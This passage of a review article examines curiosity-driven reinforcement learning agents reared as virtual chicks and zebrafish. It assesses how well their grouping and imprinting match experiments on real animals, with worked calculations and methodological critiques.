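| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Prediction error with inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

The agent itself switched on the noise, which is the hardest case for the inverse model. Learning progress lost the least with noise, but without it explored less than disagreement or ordinary prediction error. With noise, its lead over disagreement was small compared with the variation between runs.

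Rewarding prediction error remains a strong method when there is little noise. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards within one learning system. One was empowerment, which favours states where the agent's actions can lead to many distinguishable outcomes. Simple forms of curiosity often did as well as or better than elaborate ones. Plain prediction error did particularly well in Craftax, a game about gathering materials and making tools.

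### The least predictable thing in view

Lee and colleagues expected rewarding prediction error to make their agents social because companions were the least predictable parts of the environment. A wall's appearance changes only when the agent moves, and the forward model soon learns how. A companion also moves by itself, so it keeps causing errors while it is in view. PPO then strengthens the actions that keep the companion in view. McGraw and colleagues make the same argument about their artificial fish, but add that the agents must grow up with companions and eventually stop learning.

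In a bare room, an agent could keep a companion in sight from the far wall, so the hypothesis must also explain why agents stay close. The reason is probably that a nearby companion fills more of the image, so its movements change more pixels and cause larger prediction errors. If so, blurring distant objects should strengthen the attraction, and enlarging them should weaken it.

Grouping is also in tension with the purpose of the ICM. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues listed other agents among the distractions the ICM should help an agent ignore, since their movements can be hard to predict and irrelevant to the agent's goals. In a white room, the encoder may have to record the companion anyway, because it is one of the few landmarks that reveal how far the agent has turned. This cannot fully explain grouping, because Lee and colleagues also saw it in a scene full of trees and grass, and McGraw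 and colleagues saw it with rewards that use no inverse model.

Whether companions are the least predictable things in view depends on what else is there. Kim and colleagues placed a curious agent at the centre of a virtual room, where it could only turn and look. Each quarter of the room contained plain coloured spheres with one kind of behaviour, and the agent could see at most one kind at a time. Some spheres stood still, moved back and forth or wandered at random. Others chased each other, copied each other or played peekaboo, hiding when the agent looked at them and coming out when it looked away. Agents rewarded for learning progress favoured behaviour that was complex but learnable, and they built better world models than agents using RND or disagreement. The randomly wandering sphere was less predictable than any of the lifelike ones, so unpredictability alone does not distinguish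 companions from other objects. A learning-progress reward would favour companions because a companion's behaviour is hard to predict but follows rules.

Some of the companions in the rearing experiments had little of this structure. The object that Lee and colleagues put in with a solitary agent was easy to predict during each ten-step movement, but its switch to another random action at the end was impossible to predict. An agent rewarded for prediction error would keep getting reward from this object, while one rewarded for learning progress would eventually stop because it would have nothing left to learn.

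McGraw and colleagues found that four intrinsic rewards all produced grouping, and concluded that no particular type was necessary. The four were the ICM, the ICM with random features, RND, and a contrastive reward that measures how much the agent's view has changed since the previous step. All of them can continue to reward an agent for watching something that keeps changing. The study did not test disagreement or learning progress, which are less affected by noise. A flickering screen in the tank would be a useful test, because it should draw these fish away from one another if the hypothesis is right. The fish still grouped in ocean scenes with drifting particles and shimmering light, so mild distractions evidently don't prevent grouping.

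Experiments with real chicks give the hypothesis some support. *Spontaneous preference for unpredictability in the temporal contingencies between agents' motion* (Lemaire, Rosa-Salva and colleagues, 2022) reports six experiments with 276 chicks hatched in complete darkness. The next day, the researchers placed each chick for six minutes on a runway between two screens, where it saw moving objects for the first time. The screens showed a large disc and three small ones, sometimes moving like a hen and her brood. Over the six experiments, the chicks preferred displays in which the timing of one object's movement did not predict that of the others.

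So unpredictable movement can attract a newly hatched animal. But these chicks had no visual experience to learn from, which suggests that the attraction is inborn and not the result of a curiosity reward acting over many episodes. The evidence is also mixed: *Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body orientation* suggests that chicks may like variable behaviour, but it also discusses an earlier experiment in which they preferred the less variable of two objects. Lemaire and colleagues cite research in which quail chicks imprinted on objects (became attached to them) more strongly if the objects' movements depended on the chick's own behaviour, which seems more like peekaboo than like noise.

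### What following is worth

A calculation with invented errors shows when following a companion is worthwhile. Suppose the forward model's error is 0.30 per step while a moving companion is in view and 0.01 while the agent looks at a wall. The curiosity reward is the error multiplied by 0.1, the discount factor is 0.99, and moving forward reduces the reward by 0.001 per step, as in the experiments by Lee and colleagues. With this discount factor, a constant reward that continues indefinitely is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 times its value per step. The second half of the table repeats the calculation with the curiosity reward scaled by 0.001.

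| Scale of curiosity reward | Behaviour | Curiosity reward | Movement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Follow the companion | 3.0 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| 0.1 | Stand and look at the wall | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | Follow the companion | 0.03 | 0.1 | −0.07 |
| 0.001 | Stand and look at the wall | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 |

At the larger scale, following the companion earns 29 times as much net reward as looking at the wall. At the smaller scale, following earns a negative net reward, so the agent does better to stand still. The companion is still 30 times as unpredictable as the wall. The only difference is that the movement penalty is 100 times as large relative to the curiosity reward. In this example, following stops being worthwhile when the scale falls below about 0.0034.

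Experiments that weaken curiosity to find out whether it matters are harder to interpret if movement costs stay the same. Lee and colleagues tried curiosity scales of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0, and only the agents with the weakest curiosity failed to group. They took this as a sign that curiosity plays a key role. It probably does, but those agents also faced movement costs ten times as high, relative to curiosity, as in the standard set-up. A cleaner test would reduce the movement costs by the same factor as curiosity, because multiplying every reward by the same number does not change which policy is best. It would also need to reduce a small fixed bonus that their version of PPO gives for varied actions.

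McGraw and colleagues cut the curiosity reward of their fish from 1.0 to 0.001 and saw weaker social preferences. The fish had no other reward or penalty, so following other fish should have remained the best policy at either scale. The change may therefore have more to do with how PPO handles tiny rewards than with which behaviour earns the most curiosity reward.

The example also assumes that the errors stay constant, but a companion usually becomes easier to predict with experience. At a scale of 0.1, following stops being worthwhile once the error for the companion falls below 0.02, so an agent could stop following its companion during training without any change to the settings. In both of their studies, Burda and colleagues continually rescaled the curiosity reward by its recent variability. This keeps the reward from fading as the errors shrink, but it also makes the balance between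 curiosity and any fixed penalty depend on how the errors change.

### From the unpredictable to the familiar

Lee's and McGraw's agents both preferred what they had grown up with, although one might expect agents rewarded for the unpredictable to leave their old companions as soon as a stranger appears.

A reward affects behaviour only through training. Suppose a fish grows up among orange companions. They cause most of its prediction errors, so training strengthens its tendency to turn and swim towards orange shapes. Once the researchers freeze the network, the fish keeps approaching orange shapes whether or not they are still hard to predict. A blue stranger might cause much larger errors, but these can no longer change the policy. The fish may not even follow the stranger, because it never learned to respond to blue fish.

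If learning continued during the test, the agent would start with its old habits, and the stranger would become more attractive only after some rounds of training, when the larger errors in predicting it outweighed those habits. Researchers could measure how quickly the preference for the familiar fades, which should depend on the learning rate.

The agents began to group during training, when their companions were the only ones available, so grouping by itself does not require a frozen network. The learning window, the period in which the network can change, affects whether an agent chooses a familiar companion or a stranger.

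Curiosity might not hold a group together forever, even without strangers. Keller and colleagues point out that rewards based on prediction error, RND, disagreement and learning progress all fade as the agent repeats itself. (Their own alternative, 3M-Progress, compares the current world model with a frozen one from an earlier environment.) Prediction error fades less when part of a companion's movement is truly random, so the same weakness that keeps an agent in front of a noisy television could keep it beside that companion. An agent rewarded for learning progress would leave once it had learned all it could.

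### Is the learning window built in?

McGraw and colleagues defend freezing the network's weights by arguing that many animals have sensitive periods and artificial networks do not. To make the two comparable, they steadily reduced the learning rate to zero during training and then froze the weights, a procedure they call "roughly analogous" to a critical period in the brain. The biological assumption is reasonable, and a model that always learned at the same rate would have no such period. The procedure also adds no information about companions. It would preserve a habit of staring at a lamp equally well, so it builds in much less than a reward for closeness would.

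The analogy is loose in other ways. Freezing the network stops all learning, including learning how to see and move, whereas a chick that has imprinted can still learn where to find food. Freezing also ends curiosity, but a young animal can stay attached to its mother while it explores new things. A full account would have to explain how the attachment lasts while the animal remains curious.

An agent whose weights are frozen too early in training will not have learned to follow anything, and one frozen very late may find its companions so predictable that it no longer follows them. McGraw and colleagues partly addressed this by testing grouping with weights saved at 20 points during training, and the fish generally grouped more closely at later points. They tested the preference for familiar companions only after training finished.

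The window counts as built-in structure if the claim is that curiosity alone produces a preference for the familiar, since Lee and colleagues say the result depends on it. If the claim is instead that curiosity followed by a sensitive period produces this preference, the window is part of the hypothesis, and the evidence for sensitive periods in animals is a good reason to include it. A stronger test of this second claim would freeze only the part of the policy that recognises companions and let the rest keep learning. The agent would then still be curious when it met a stranger, and its attachment would have to compete with that curiosity.

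## Rearing experiments with virtual chicks

If curiosity followed by a learning window is enough to make agents seek company, agents reared together should group and agents reared alone should not. Lee and colleagues tested this in five experiments on agents with bodies modelled on newborn birds. They worked in the Indiana University laboratory of Justin and Samantha Wood, which also rears real chicks and has since given real and virtual chicks the same upbringing and tests. The virtual chicks form groups and attachments, but they are much worse than real chicks at recognising what they are attached to.

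### Grouping in a white room and a natural scene

In the first experiment, ten agents with yellow bodies learned together in the 60-metre white room. Each had the 96-by-96-pixel camera, curiosity reward and movement costs described earlier. The learning rate, which sets how far each update can change a network, fell steadily from 0.001 to zero during training. The agents spread out at first as they explored, but later began to seek one another out. Lee and colleagues then froze the networks and ran 50 test episodes, in which the nearest neighbour index averaged 0.22. This means an agent's nearest companion was, on average, less than a quarter as far away as it would be if the agents were placed at random.

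Agents that picked every action at random scored about 0.85 in the same room. They are a weak control, because random steps tend to cancel out and leave an agent near its starting point. Ten agents that had each independently learned to head for the same corner would also have scored far below the random agents. The probability of such a large difference between the trained and random agents arising by chance was below 10^−42, but this figure compares test episodes, and all the trained episodes came from the same ten networks. It is therefore strong evidence that these ten agents grouped, but much weaker evidence that another ten would.

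In the second experiment, Lee and colleagues changed the lighting during the tests, moving the light by up to 90 degrees in steps of 15 and separately varying its brightness from a quarter of the original level to double. The agents had trained under a single light, yet they grouped far more closely than random agents in every new lighting condition. Lee and colleagues call this a form of invariant recognition, the ability to recognise something when its appearance changes. That seems generous, because the bodies were yellow and the room was white, so an agent could pass the test by approaching anything that wasn't wall.

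The third experiment had a harder setting and a much better control. Lee and colleagues reared ten agents together in the natural scene, inside the circular fence, and another ten there without companions, then tested each set as a group. The index was 0.40 for the agents reared together, about 0.96 for random agents and 1.19 for the agents reared alone. Both reared sets had the same bodies, cameras, curiosity reward and fence, so these cannot produce grouping by themselves, and the agents also needed to grow up with companions. Lee and colleagues describe the agents reared alone as similar to random ones, but if anything they kept further apart.

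The agents stood closer together in the natural scene than in the white room, even though their index was higher (0.40 compared with 0.22), which would suggest looser grouping. This is possible because the index depends on the size of the space. Ignoring edge effects, the expected distance to the nearest neighbour under random placement is half the square root of the area per agent. For ten agents, this is about 9.5 metres in the white room and 2.9 metres inside the fence of the natural scene. Multiplying by the index gives actual distances of about 2.1 metres in the white room and 1.2 metres in the natural scene.

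In the fourth experiment, Lee and colleagues repeated the third with different artificial brains. They gave the image-processing parts of the policy network and the world model 2, 4 or 15 layers, set the camera to 64, 96 or 128 pixels a side, and varied the strength of the curiosity reward. The agents grouped in every version except the one with the weakest curiosity reward, where the penalty for movement was also relatively large. Agents in that version scored no differently from random agents.

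The versions that did group may be more useful. Each was trained separately, so together they make it unlikely that the original grouping was a fluke. They also suggest that grouping needs little computing power. Lee and colleagues say this may be why fish and insects can group with small brains.

### An attachment to a moving object

In the fifth experiment, Lee and colleagues reared each agent without companions in a smaller white room with one object that moved at random. They then froze the network, put the agent in the middle of the room and placed two rotating objects on opposite sides. One was the object the agent had grown up with, and the other differed from it only in colour or only in shape. Over 35 trials for each comparison, the agents spent significantly more than half their time near the familiar object, whichever object they had grown up with. They had never seen another object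 during training, so they could not have practised telling objects apart.

Lee and colleagues say this reproduces the classic imprinting effect. In a 2023 workshop paper, *Imprinting in autonomous artificial agents using deep reinforcement learning*, they conclude that general-purpose learning is enough for agents to learn core social behaviours.

"Social" is a doubtful description of what these agents learned. The agent became attached to an object that never responded to it, so the attraction doesn't depend on anything that only a companion can do. In the group experiments, companions were also the main things that moved by themselves, so the results don't show whether the agents liked company or unpredictable movement. Lee and colleagues could have tested this by rearing agents with both companions and equally mobile objects that didn't respond to them. An agent with no special interest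 in companions would probably have divided its time between the two.

This is a smaller problem for the model than it may seem, because real chicks also become attached to things that cannot respond. McCabe (2019), in *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, describes experiments in which chicks imprinted on coloured boxes and cylinders. Outside the laboratory, the first conspicuous moving thing a chick meets is usually its mother or a sibling, so a general attraction to such things would normally lead it to the right animals. On this view, imprinting is social because its usual targets are other chickens, and the underlying mechanism need not be specifically social. Attraction within a group is also mutual, unlike attachment to a box, and two agents that approach each other will close the gap faster than one agent following an object that does not respond.

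### The same upbringing for real and virtual chicks

Lee and colleagues compared their agents with random agents and with one another, but not with chicks. Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, using a digital twin experiment, which raises and tests virtual animals in a copy of the conditions that real ones experienced. In their version of Alan Turing's test, a machine passes if its average behaviour is at least as close to the chicks' average as a typical chick's behaviour is.

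The chick data came from an experiment that Justin Wood published in 2013. The chicks hatched in darkness, and each then lived alone in a chamber with screens on two walls. For the first week, the only object each chick saw was a virtual one that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. Each chick then had two kinds of test. In the imprinting trials, one screen showed the familiar object and the other was blank. In the recognition trials, one screen showed the familiar object from one of 12 ranges of viewpoints, 11 of them new to the chick, and the other showed an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour.

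In the recognition trials, the unfamiliar object always appeared from the viewpoint the chick was used to. In most trials, it therefore matched the chick's earlier experience more closely, pixel for pixel, than the familiar object did. A chick that approached the more similar image would usually choose the wrong object.

Pak and colleagues reared 312 virtual chicks in copies of these chambers, with no reward except curiosity. A third used the ICM, a third RND and a third a contrastive reward. Each trained for a million steps before the researchers froze its network. The table gives the results of the imprinting trials, where an animal with no preference would score 50 per cent.

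| Group | Average time near the familiar object |
|---|---|
| Real chicks | 88% |
| Virtual chicks, ICM | 67% |
| Virtual chicks, RND | 59% |
| Virtual chicks, contrastive reward | 50% |

All the real chicks imprinted, but only 37 per cent of the virtual ones did. The hypothesis that curiosity draws agents to the least predictable thing in view may explain why so few virtual chicks imprinted. The object that Lee and colleagues used kept switching to new random movements, whereas the object in this experiment repeated the same short cycle. A world model could learn to predict that cycle, and the curiosity reward for watching it would then shrink. Yet all the real chicks became attached to the object, so either their attachment doesn't rely on this kind of curiosity or something else supports it.

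In the recognition trials, 87 per cent of the real chicks reliably chose the familiar object across viewpoints, compared with 5 per cent of the virtual chicks. Pak and colleagues take the virtual chicks' result as evidence that machines can learn the task. This evidence is weak if they judged each virtual chick by the 5 per cent significance level they used for the real ones, since a few of the 312 would pass by luck. A larger share of the virtual chicks, 21 per cent, preferred the unfamiliar object.

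The virtual chicks also varied much more in their behaviour than the real ones did, even though they had identical network designs and simple surroundings and differed only in their random starting weights and later experiences. Real chicks differ genetically as well, yet nearly all of them ended up behaving in much the same way. Pak and colleagues suspect that reliably reaching the same outcome is a core feature of biological intelligence. If so, explaining how a species learns a behaviour takes more than showing that some agents can learn it.

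### Rewarding the attachment directly

The virtual chicks may have failed at recognition because curiosity gave them too little reason to attend to the object. *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* (Garimella, Pak and colleagues, 2024) removed that possibility by rewarding its agents for imprinting. At each step, an agent's reward was the fraction of its field of view that the object filled, so it was rewarded for approaching and looking at the object. Because this extrinsic reward builds in the imprinting, the study is not evidence that attachment emerges from curiosity.

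The test required separating an object from its background. Real chicks had spent five days with one object turning, always in front of the same background image. They then saw that object and a new one, each on familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds and from three viewing angles. The chicks recognised the familiar object in every combination.

The agents learned to approach the object in almost every case, but they never learned to recognise it independently of the background. With both objects on the familiar background, or both on an unfamiliar one, the basic agents chose at random. This makes sense because an agent that headed for the background during training would have found the object there every time, so it could earn the reward without learning to tell the object from the background.

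Garimella and colleagues then tried to improve the agents by giving them larger visual networks, a simulated retina that responds to change, a short-term memory and ten times as much training. None of these changes worked. They also gave some agents visual networks already trained on huge collections of pictures. One of these was Segment Anything, a system built to separate objects from their surroundings. Parts of these networks picked out the object correctly, but the agents still failed, so Garimella and colleagues suspect that the hard part is learning which visual features to use.

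Another result from the laboratory supports this diagnosis. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, removed reinforcement learning. They collected 80,000 images from a virtual chick's viewpoint as it moved about a chamber and turned its head towards a single object. They used these images to train transformers, general-purpose networks with no built-in assumptions about space. The networks learned to give similar descriptions to images that occurred close together in time. Before training, the networks grouped new objects by colour, but afterwards all except the smallest grouped them by shape, as chicks do.

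When Pandey and colleagues shuffled the order of the images, the networks failed to learn about shape. Restricting the agent's movement also hurt learning. Of ten extra networks trained on the full range of views, nine learned to group by shape, but only four of ten did so without views that moved towards or away from the object. A chick's own movement may therefore supply much of the variety it needs, even in a room with one object.

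So a chick's view of a nearly empty room contains enough information to learn about shape. But Garimella and colleagues had also given their agents visual networks trained in a similar way, on simulated chick's-eye images, and these agents failed too. The test requires an agent to act on its visual knowledge, and general learning can produce the right knowledge without producing that behaviour.

### Preferences present at hatching

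Curiosity-driven agents need many training steps before they approach anything in particular, whereas chicks have preferences before they see anything. Lemaire and colleagues found that chicks with no visual experience are attracted even to unpredictable movement. If evolution supplies such preferences, a model that learns them from scratch may not explain how chicks get them.

The evidence from brain lesions is hard to explain by general learning alone. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* describes experiments on a region of the chick forebrain that is critical for imprinting. Destroying this region abolished learned preferences for artificial objects such as a coloured box, but only partly removed preferences for a stuffed jungle fowl, the wild bird that domestic chickens probably resemble most closely. Researchers took the fowl apart, presented the pieces in different arrangements and traced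 the remaining attraction to the head and neck, and later to the natural arrangement of eyes and mouth. A chick therefore seems to have both a learned attachment and an unlearned attraction to hen-like features, whereas the virtual chicks of Lee and colleagues have only the learned attachment.

Some inborn preferences are short-lived. Versace, Ragusa and Vallortigara (2019), in *A transient time window for early predispositions in newborn chicks*, tested three breeds of chick for a preference for objects that change speed, as living things do. All three had it on the first day after hatching but not on the third. The preference might direct a chick towards its mother and then be replaced by what the chick has learned about her.

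Inborn preferences can also distort what a chick appears to have learned. In *Spontaneous biases enhance generalization in the neonate brain*, chicks that had imprinted on one shade of red sometimes preferred a different shade, although a learner without biases should prefer the original. The chicks favoured only certain new colours, so a general taste for novelty would not explain this. More likely, they found some colours more attractive to begin with. The agents of Lee and colleagues preferred the familiar object in every comparison, so they were more consistent than real chicks.

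*Multiple weak biases support adaptive choices without prior experience* (Versace and de Bivort, 2026) presents a mathematical model of why such preferences might be numerous but weak. A strong preference for red would help a chick find its mother, but it would also make the chick follow other red objects. The model predicts that evolution will favour preferences for features that hens usually have and other things rarely have, and that a chick will do best by responding when several of these features occur together.

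Some invented numbers show how much this can help. Suppose one object in a hundred is a hen, and that 90 per cent of hens but only 10 per cent of other objects are reddish. A reddish object then has about an 8 per cent chance of being a hen. Suppose also that moving upwards and having a face-like pattern are equally good clues, and that the three features occur independently within each group. About 73 per cent of hens then have all three, compared with 0.1 per cent of other objects, so an object with all three has about an 88 per cent chance of being a hen. If each preference is too weak to trigger an approach by itself, a chick can ignore most reddish objects and still find its mother. In Queen Mary University of London's *Unsupervised strategies for naive animals* (2026), Versace says that weak and transient preferences reduce false alarms, although it seems counterintuitive at first that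 evolution would produce them.

The model explains how a chick can make a sensible choice before it has learned anything, and it may help explain why real chicks imprint much more reliably than virtual ones. If several weak preferences all favour approaching a moving object, the chicks' behaviour is less likely to diverge. But the model explains little about how a chick comes to prefer a box of one colour to a box of another, or how it recognises that box from behind. General learning explains these abilities better, since evolution cannot have prepared chicks for the objects on a laboratory screen. The two explanations are compatible. Adding a weak preference for changes of speed to the agents of Pak and colleagues would show whether more than 37 per cent of them then imprint.

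### Brain, body and what comes before hatching

The Wood laboratory has itself found one of the biases most resistant to change in chicks. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) reared chicks in virtual worlds where an object repeatedly disappeared behind one of two screens. In the natural world, the object always came back from behind the screen it had gone behind. In the unnatural world, it always came back from behind the other screen, which was just as predictable. After thousands of these events, the researchers hid the object and left it hidden while the chick searched.

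All eight chicks, four from each world, searched longer near the screen where the object had disappeared, even though the chicks from the unnatural world had never seen it come back from there. Wood and colleagues conclude that the chicks expect objects to continue to exist and to move along continuous paths. A simpler rule, such as going to where the object was last visible, would produce the same searching. Either way, something prevented the unnatural-world chicks from learning a perfectly regular pattern that a fully flexible learner should have learned.

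Their explanation for this rigidity still leaves a large role for learning. Before birth or hatching, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina. Much like objects, the waves hold together and move along continuous paths, so a brain that learns from them could come to expect objects before seeing any. A critical period might then make that expectation hard to change. The researchers present this as speculation and did not interfere with the waves to test it. If it is right, a bias can be present at hatching without genes specifying its content, and evidence from newly hatched chicks cannot by itself rule out general learning.

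In 2026 the laboratory combined these ideas in *Flexible Brains + Structured Bodies*, which argues that brains are general-purpose and highly adaptable, while bodies are relatively fixed and suited to particular kinds of information. On this view, eyes, ears, skin and muscles filter what reaches the brain, so the brain can acquire specialised knowledge without starting with any. Samantha Wood made the same case in a March 2026 talk, *Using digital twins to probe the origins of intelligence*. This position is compatible with the earlier claim that general learning suffices for grouping, since the agents of Lee and colleagues also had bodies, but it narrows that claim by counting the body as part of the explanation.

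In their work on shape, Pandey and colleagues describe their transformers as generic, but their training program also altered the images at random, for example by removing or shifting the colours. In tests with video from human adults, networks trained without these alterations continued to group objects by colour. Altering the colours makes colour unreliable during training, which strongly encourages a network to use shape instead. The researchers then replaced the alterations with a simulated retina that detects colour only near its centre, and all but the smallest networks learned about shape again. The encouragement to use shape now came from the eye, where an animal could plausibly have it, rather than from the training program. However, the simulated eye was roughly human, so the result doesn't show how a chick learns about shape.

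According to Pandey and colleagues, both sides in the older debate accept that genes give an animal a head start in learning. Nativists think the head start includes specific content, such as expectations about objects or numbers, while empiricists think it is general. A structured body gives empiricists a way to explain some apparently specific preferences. An eye that responds mainly to change could lead a chick to prefer moving objects even if its brain contained no idea of an animal. A preference for two eyes above a mouth over the same parts rearranged is much harder to explain by the structure of the eye. Activity before hatching might conceivably produce that preference, but nobody has yet reared a virtual chick that acquires it this way.

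## Matched experiments with real and virtual fish

Virtual chicks became attached to objects much less reliably than real chicks did, but the same laboratory has matched real animals more closely with virtual fish. In 2024, McGraw and colleagues recreated two published zebrafish studies in a video game engine. One study had tracked young zebrafish as they began to swim together, and the other had tested whether zebrafish prefer companions that look like the ones they grew up with. The team reared virtual fish in the recreated environments, with curiosity as their only reward, and gave them versions of the original tests. The virtual fish developed both behaviours, in some respects more strongly than real fish do.

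### Two zebrafish studies and their copies

Robert Hinz and Gonzalo de Polavieja published the first study in 2017. They tracked zebrafish from 6 to 24 days after fertilisation and tested adults at 150 days. To reproduce it in simulation, McGraw and colleagues built a white-walled tank 20 body lengths across and reared 20 virtual fish in it together, each with its own network. They repeated this with each of four curiosity rewards: the ICM, the ICM with random features, RND and the contrastive reward. They saved every fish's network at 20 evenly spaced points in training, then switched learning off and tested the saved versions in a circular arena 16 body lengths across.

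Successive saved versions stood for successive days of a real fish's life, but nothing determines how many training steps should equal a day. The comparison can therefore show that attraction grows gradually in both kinds of fish, but not that it grows at the same rate. According to the paper's supplement, the saved versions were 40,000 steps apart, so 20 of them cover 800,000 steps, although the methods describe two million steps of training.

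*Zebrafish choose adult companions based on experience as juveniles* (University of Texas at Austin, 2004) describes the second study, by Raymond Engeszer, Michael Ryan and David Parichy. They used ordinary striped zebrafish and an unstriped variety that differs by a single unit of one gene. About 40 young fish of each variety grew up in separate tanks, each with three companions of its own variety or three of the other. Once a fish was mature, the researchers put it in the middle chamber of a three-chambered tank, with four striped fish at one end and four unstriped fish at the other. Plastic layers between the chambers blocked chemical and vocal cues, so the fish had to choose by sight.

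McGraw and colleagues replaced stripes with colours. Four orange fish grew up together in a small white cup, and four blue fish in another. After training, each fish went alone into a chamber with 11 orange fish on one side and 11 blue fish on the other.

The researchers did not adjust the virtual fish to match data from the real ones. This makes any resemblance more informative, since a model with enough adjustable parameters can reproduce almost any curve. They still had to choose a body, an eye and a set of actions, and some of these choices varied between experiments. In the first experiment, a virtual fish could swim fast or slowly but never stop, while in the later ones it could swim forward or stay where it was.

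### Swimming in pairs

The first tests used pairs of fish. Real zebrafish stay closer together as they mature, and the virtual fish also drew closer as training went on. With all four rewards, the pairs were significantly closer than in shuffled recordings, which matched one fish's positions with the other's from unrelated moments. Real zebrafish begin turning towards each other at about seven days old and do so more often as they grow, and the virtual fish gradually developed the same tendency.

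Real fish also swam side by side, whereas the virtual fish, with their single forward eye, mostly lined up front to back. McGraw and colleagues suggest that both might be following the same strategy of keeping companions in view. If this is right, the difference in formation comes from the fish's bodies rather than from learning.

### The attraction rule

Distances show that fish are close together but not how they choose where to go. Hinz and de Polavieja explained the choice with a simple rule. Part of the time a fish ignores the others and is equally likely to turn left or right. The rest of the time it picks one of the other fish at random and turns towards it. If *p* is the share of time it spends following, and there are *N*₁ fish on one side and *N*₂ on the other, the chance that it turns towards the first side is

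*P*(*N*₁ | *N*₁:*N*₂) = *p* · *N*₁/(*N*₁ + *N*₂) + (1 − *p*)/2

In adult zebrafish *p* is 0.54. Suppose an adult has three companions, all on its left. Whenever it follows, it turns left, which contributes 0.54 to the probability of a left turn. When it ignores them, it turns left half the time, which adds 0.23, for a total of 0.77. If only one companion is on its left and the other two are on its right, following contributes a third of 0.54, or 0.18, and the total is 0.41. The fish is therefore more likely to turn towards the pair, but it turns towards the lone fish quite often.

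The rule also makes a prediction that does not depend on *p*. With three fish on one side, the chance of turning to the empty side is (1 − *p*)/2. Using this to eliminate *p* from the formula for one fish against two gives

*P*(1 | 1:2) = 1/3 + *P*(0 | 0:3)/3

For an adult, this is 1/3 + 0.23/3, which is again 0.41. In *Simple rule explains complex group swimming patterns* (2017), de Polavieja argues that such predictions make the rule very strong, because researchers often have to add parameters to make a model mimic their data.

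McGraw and colleagues found that both real and virtual fish fitted this equation, whichever curiosity reward the virtual fish had. The youngest fish hardly test the equation, because a fish that turns entirely at random also satisfies it, with both probabilities equal to 0.5. Older fish can rule out some alternatives. For example, if an adult joined the larger group whenever it followed at all, it would turn towards a lone fish only 23 per cent of the time, as if nobody were there, rather than 41 per cent.

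The rule extends to larger groups. The table shows what it predicts for an adult with six companions.

| Companions on each side | Chance of turning to the first side |
|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0.50 |
| 4 and 2 | 0.59 |
| 5 and 1 | 0.68 |
| 6 and 0 | 0.77 |

Each fish that changes sides adds the same amount, 0.09. In groups of seven, the virtual fish mostly followed this kind of straight line, as young zebrafish do.

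Most of the change as a zebrafish grows up comes from *p*, which rises from 0.01 at 6 days to 0.47 at 24 days and 0.54 in adults. A very young fish therefore already has the same rule but hardly ever applies it. In the virtual fish, *p* rose through the early and middle parts of training and reached at least the adult value with every reward. Attraction was stronger with some rewards than with others, but the fish for each reward grew up together in one tank, so the difference could have come from the reward or from how that group happened to develop.

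### Why three fish attracted more than one

If a fish picks a companion at random and all its companions are on the left, three companions should attract it no more than one would, because any fish it picks will be on the left. Real zebrafish behaved this way, but the virtual fish turned more often towards three fish than towards one. McGraw and colleagues note that a different rule, which Alfonso Pérez-Escudero and de Polavieja had proposed for three-spined sticklebacks, can explain the virtual fish's behaviour.

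Another explanation is that virtual fish turn towards whichever neighbour looks largest. To measure turning, the researchers showed each network 600 still images of every arrangement, with each neighbour placed at random within its assigned side. With three neighbours, each is equally likely to be the nearest. A fish that always turned towards the nearest one would therefore turn towards a lone fish a third of the time when two were on the other side, as if it chose a neighbour at random. If it also responded more reliably to closer neighbours, three fish would attract it more than one would, because the nearest of three is usually closer than a single neighbour. This policy would reproduce both the equation that the virtual fish fitted and the result that did not match.

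Sorting the images by which neighbour was nearest would test whether the virtual fish follow the closest one. De Polavieja says his team considered this rule for real zebrafish, but random choice fitted better. If the virtual fish do follow their nearest neighbour, they reach averages similar to those of real fish by a different method.

The mismatch also affects what *p* means for virtual fish. McGraw and colleagues estimated it from three arrangements (two fish against one, three against none and one against none) and took the average. Under the rule, all three estimates should be the same apart from measurement error. In virtual fish, one neighbour produces a lower estimate than three. The average is therefore a useful index of attraction, but it doesn't measure the share of time spent following. A network that leans slightly towards its neighbours in every image could get the same score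 as one that follows firmly half the time.

The measurements also differ because Hinz and de Polavieja calculated turning probabilities from freely swimming fish, whereas the virtual fish responded to pictures from a fixed position. The pictures make it possible to vary only the number of neighbours, but they do not show what a virtual fish does after its first turn, when its view has changed and the others have moved.

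### Grouping in an ocean scene

White walls make companions easy to see, so for the second experiment McGraw and colleagues moved the virtual fish to a seabed with detailed sand, shadows, drifting particles and shimmering light. This experiment had no counterpart with real fish. They trained the fish in groups of 16, some blue and others orange, for a million steps. The average distance between the fish fell early in training with both colours and all four rewards.

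The ocean scene shows that grouping can develop without a plain background, but the evidence is less thorough than for pairs in the white tank. The researchers measured the distances while the fish were still learning, and their shuffled recordings covered only the pairs in the first experiment. To save computing time, they also used four networks, each controlling four bodies. Bodies that share a network respond identically to the same view, so if that network had learned to head for a particular patch of light, all four would have gathered there without being attracted to one another. Shuffled recordings from the ocean scene would help to rule this out.

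### A preference for familiar colours

The real zebrafish studied by Engeszer and colleagues preferred the kind of fish they had grown up with, whatever they looked like themselves. The University of Texas at Austin reported that test fish "invariably" stayed near the familiar kind, some for 595 of 600 seconds. According to McGraw and colleagues, the average was about 62 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no preference.

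Each virtual fish had 1,000 trials of 3,000 steps. The virtual fish also preferred the familiar colour with all four rewards, and most of them spent almost all their time near it. They chose the colour of the companions they were reared with, whether orange or blue, so a general attraction to one colour cannot explain the result.

Unlike Engeszer and colleagues, the researchers did not rear any fish with companions of the other colour. That control is essential with real fish, because genes that affect a fish's appearance might also affect which companions it prefers. It matters less with virtual fish, because their body colour has no connection to their networks, except that a fish might glimpse itself through its camera.

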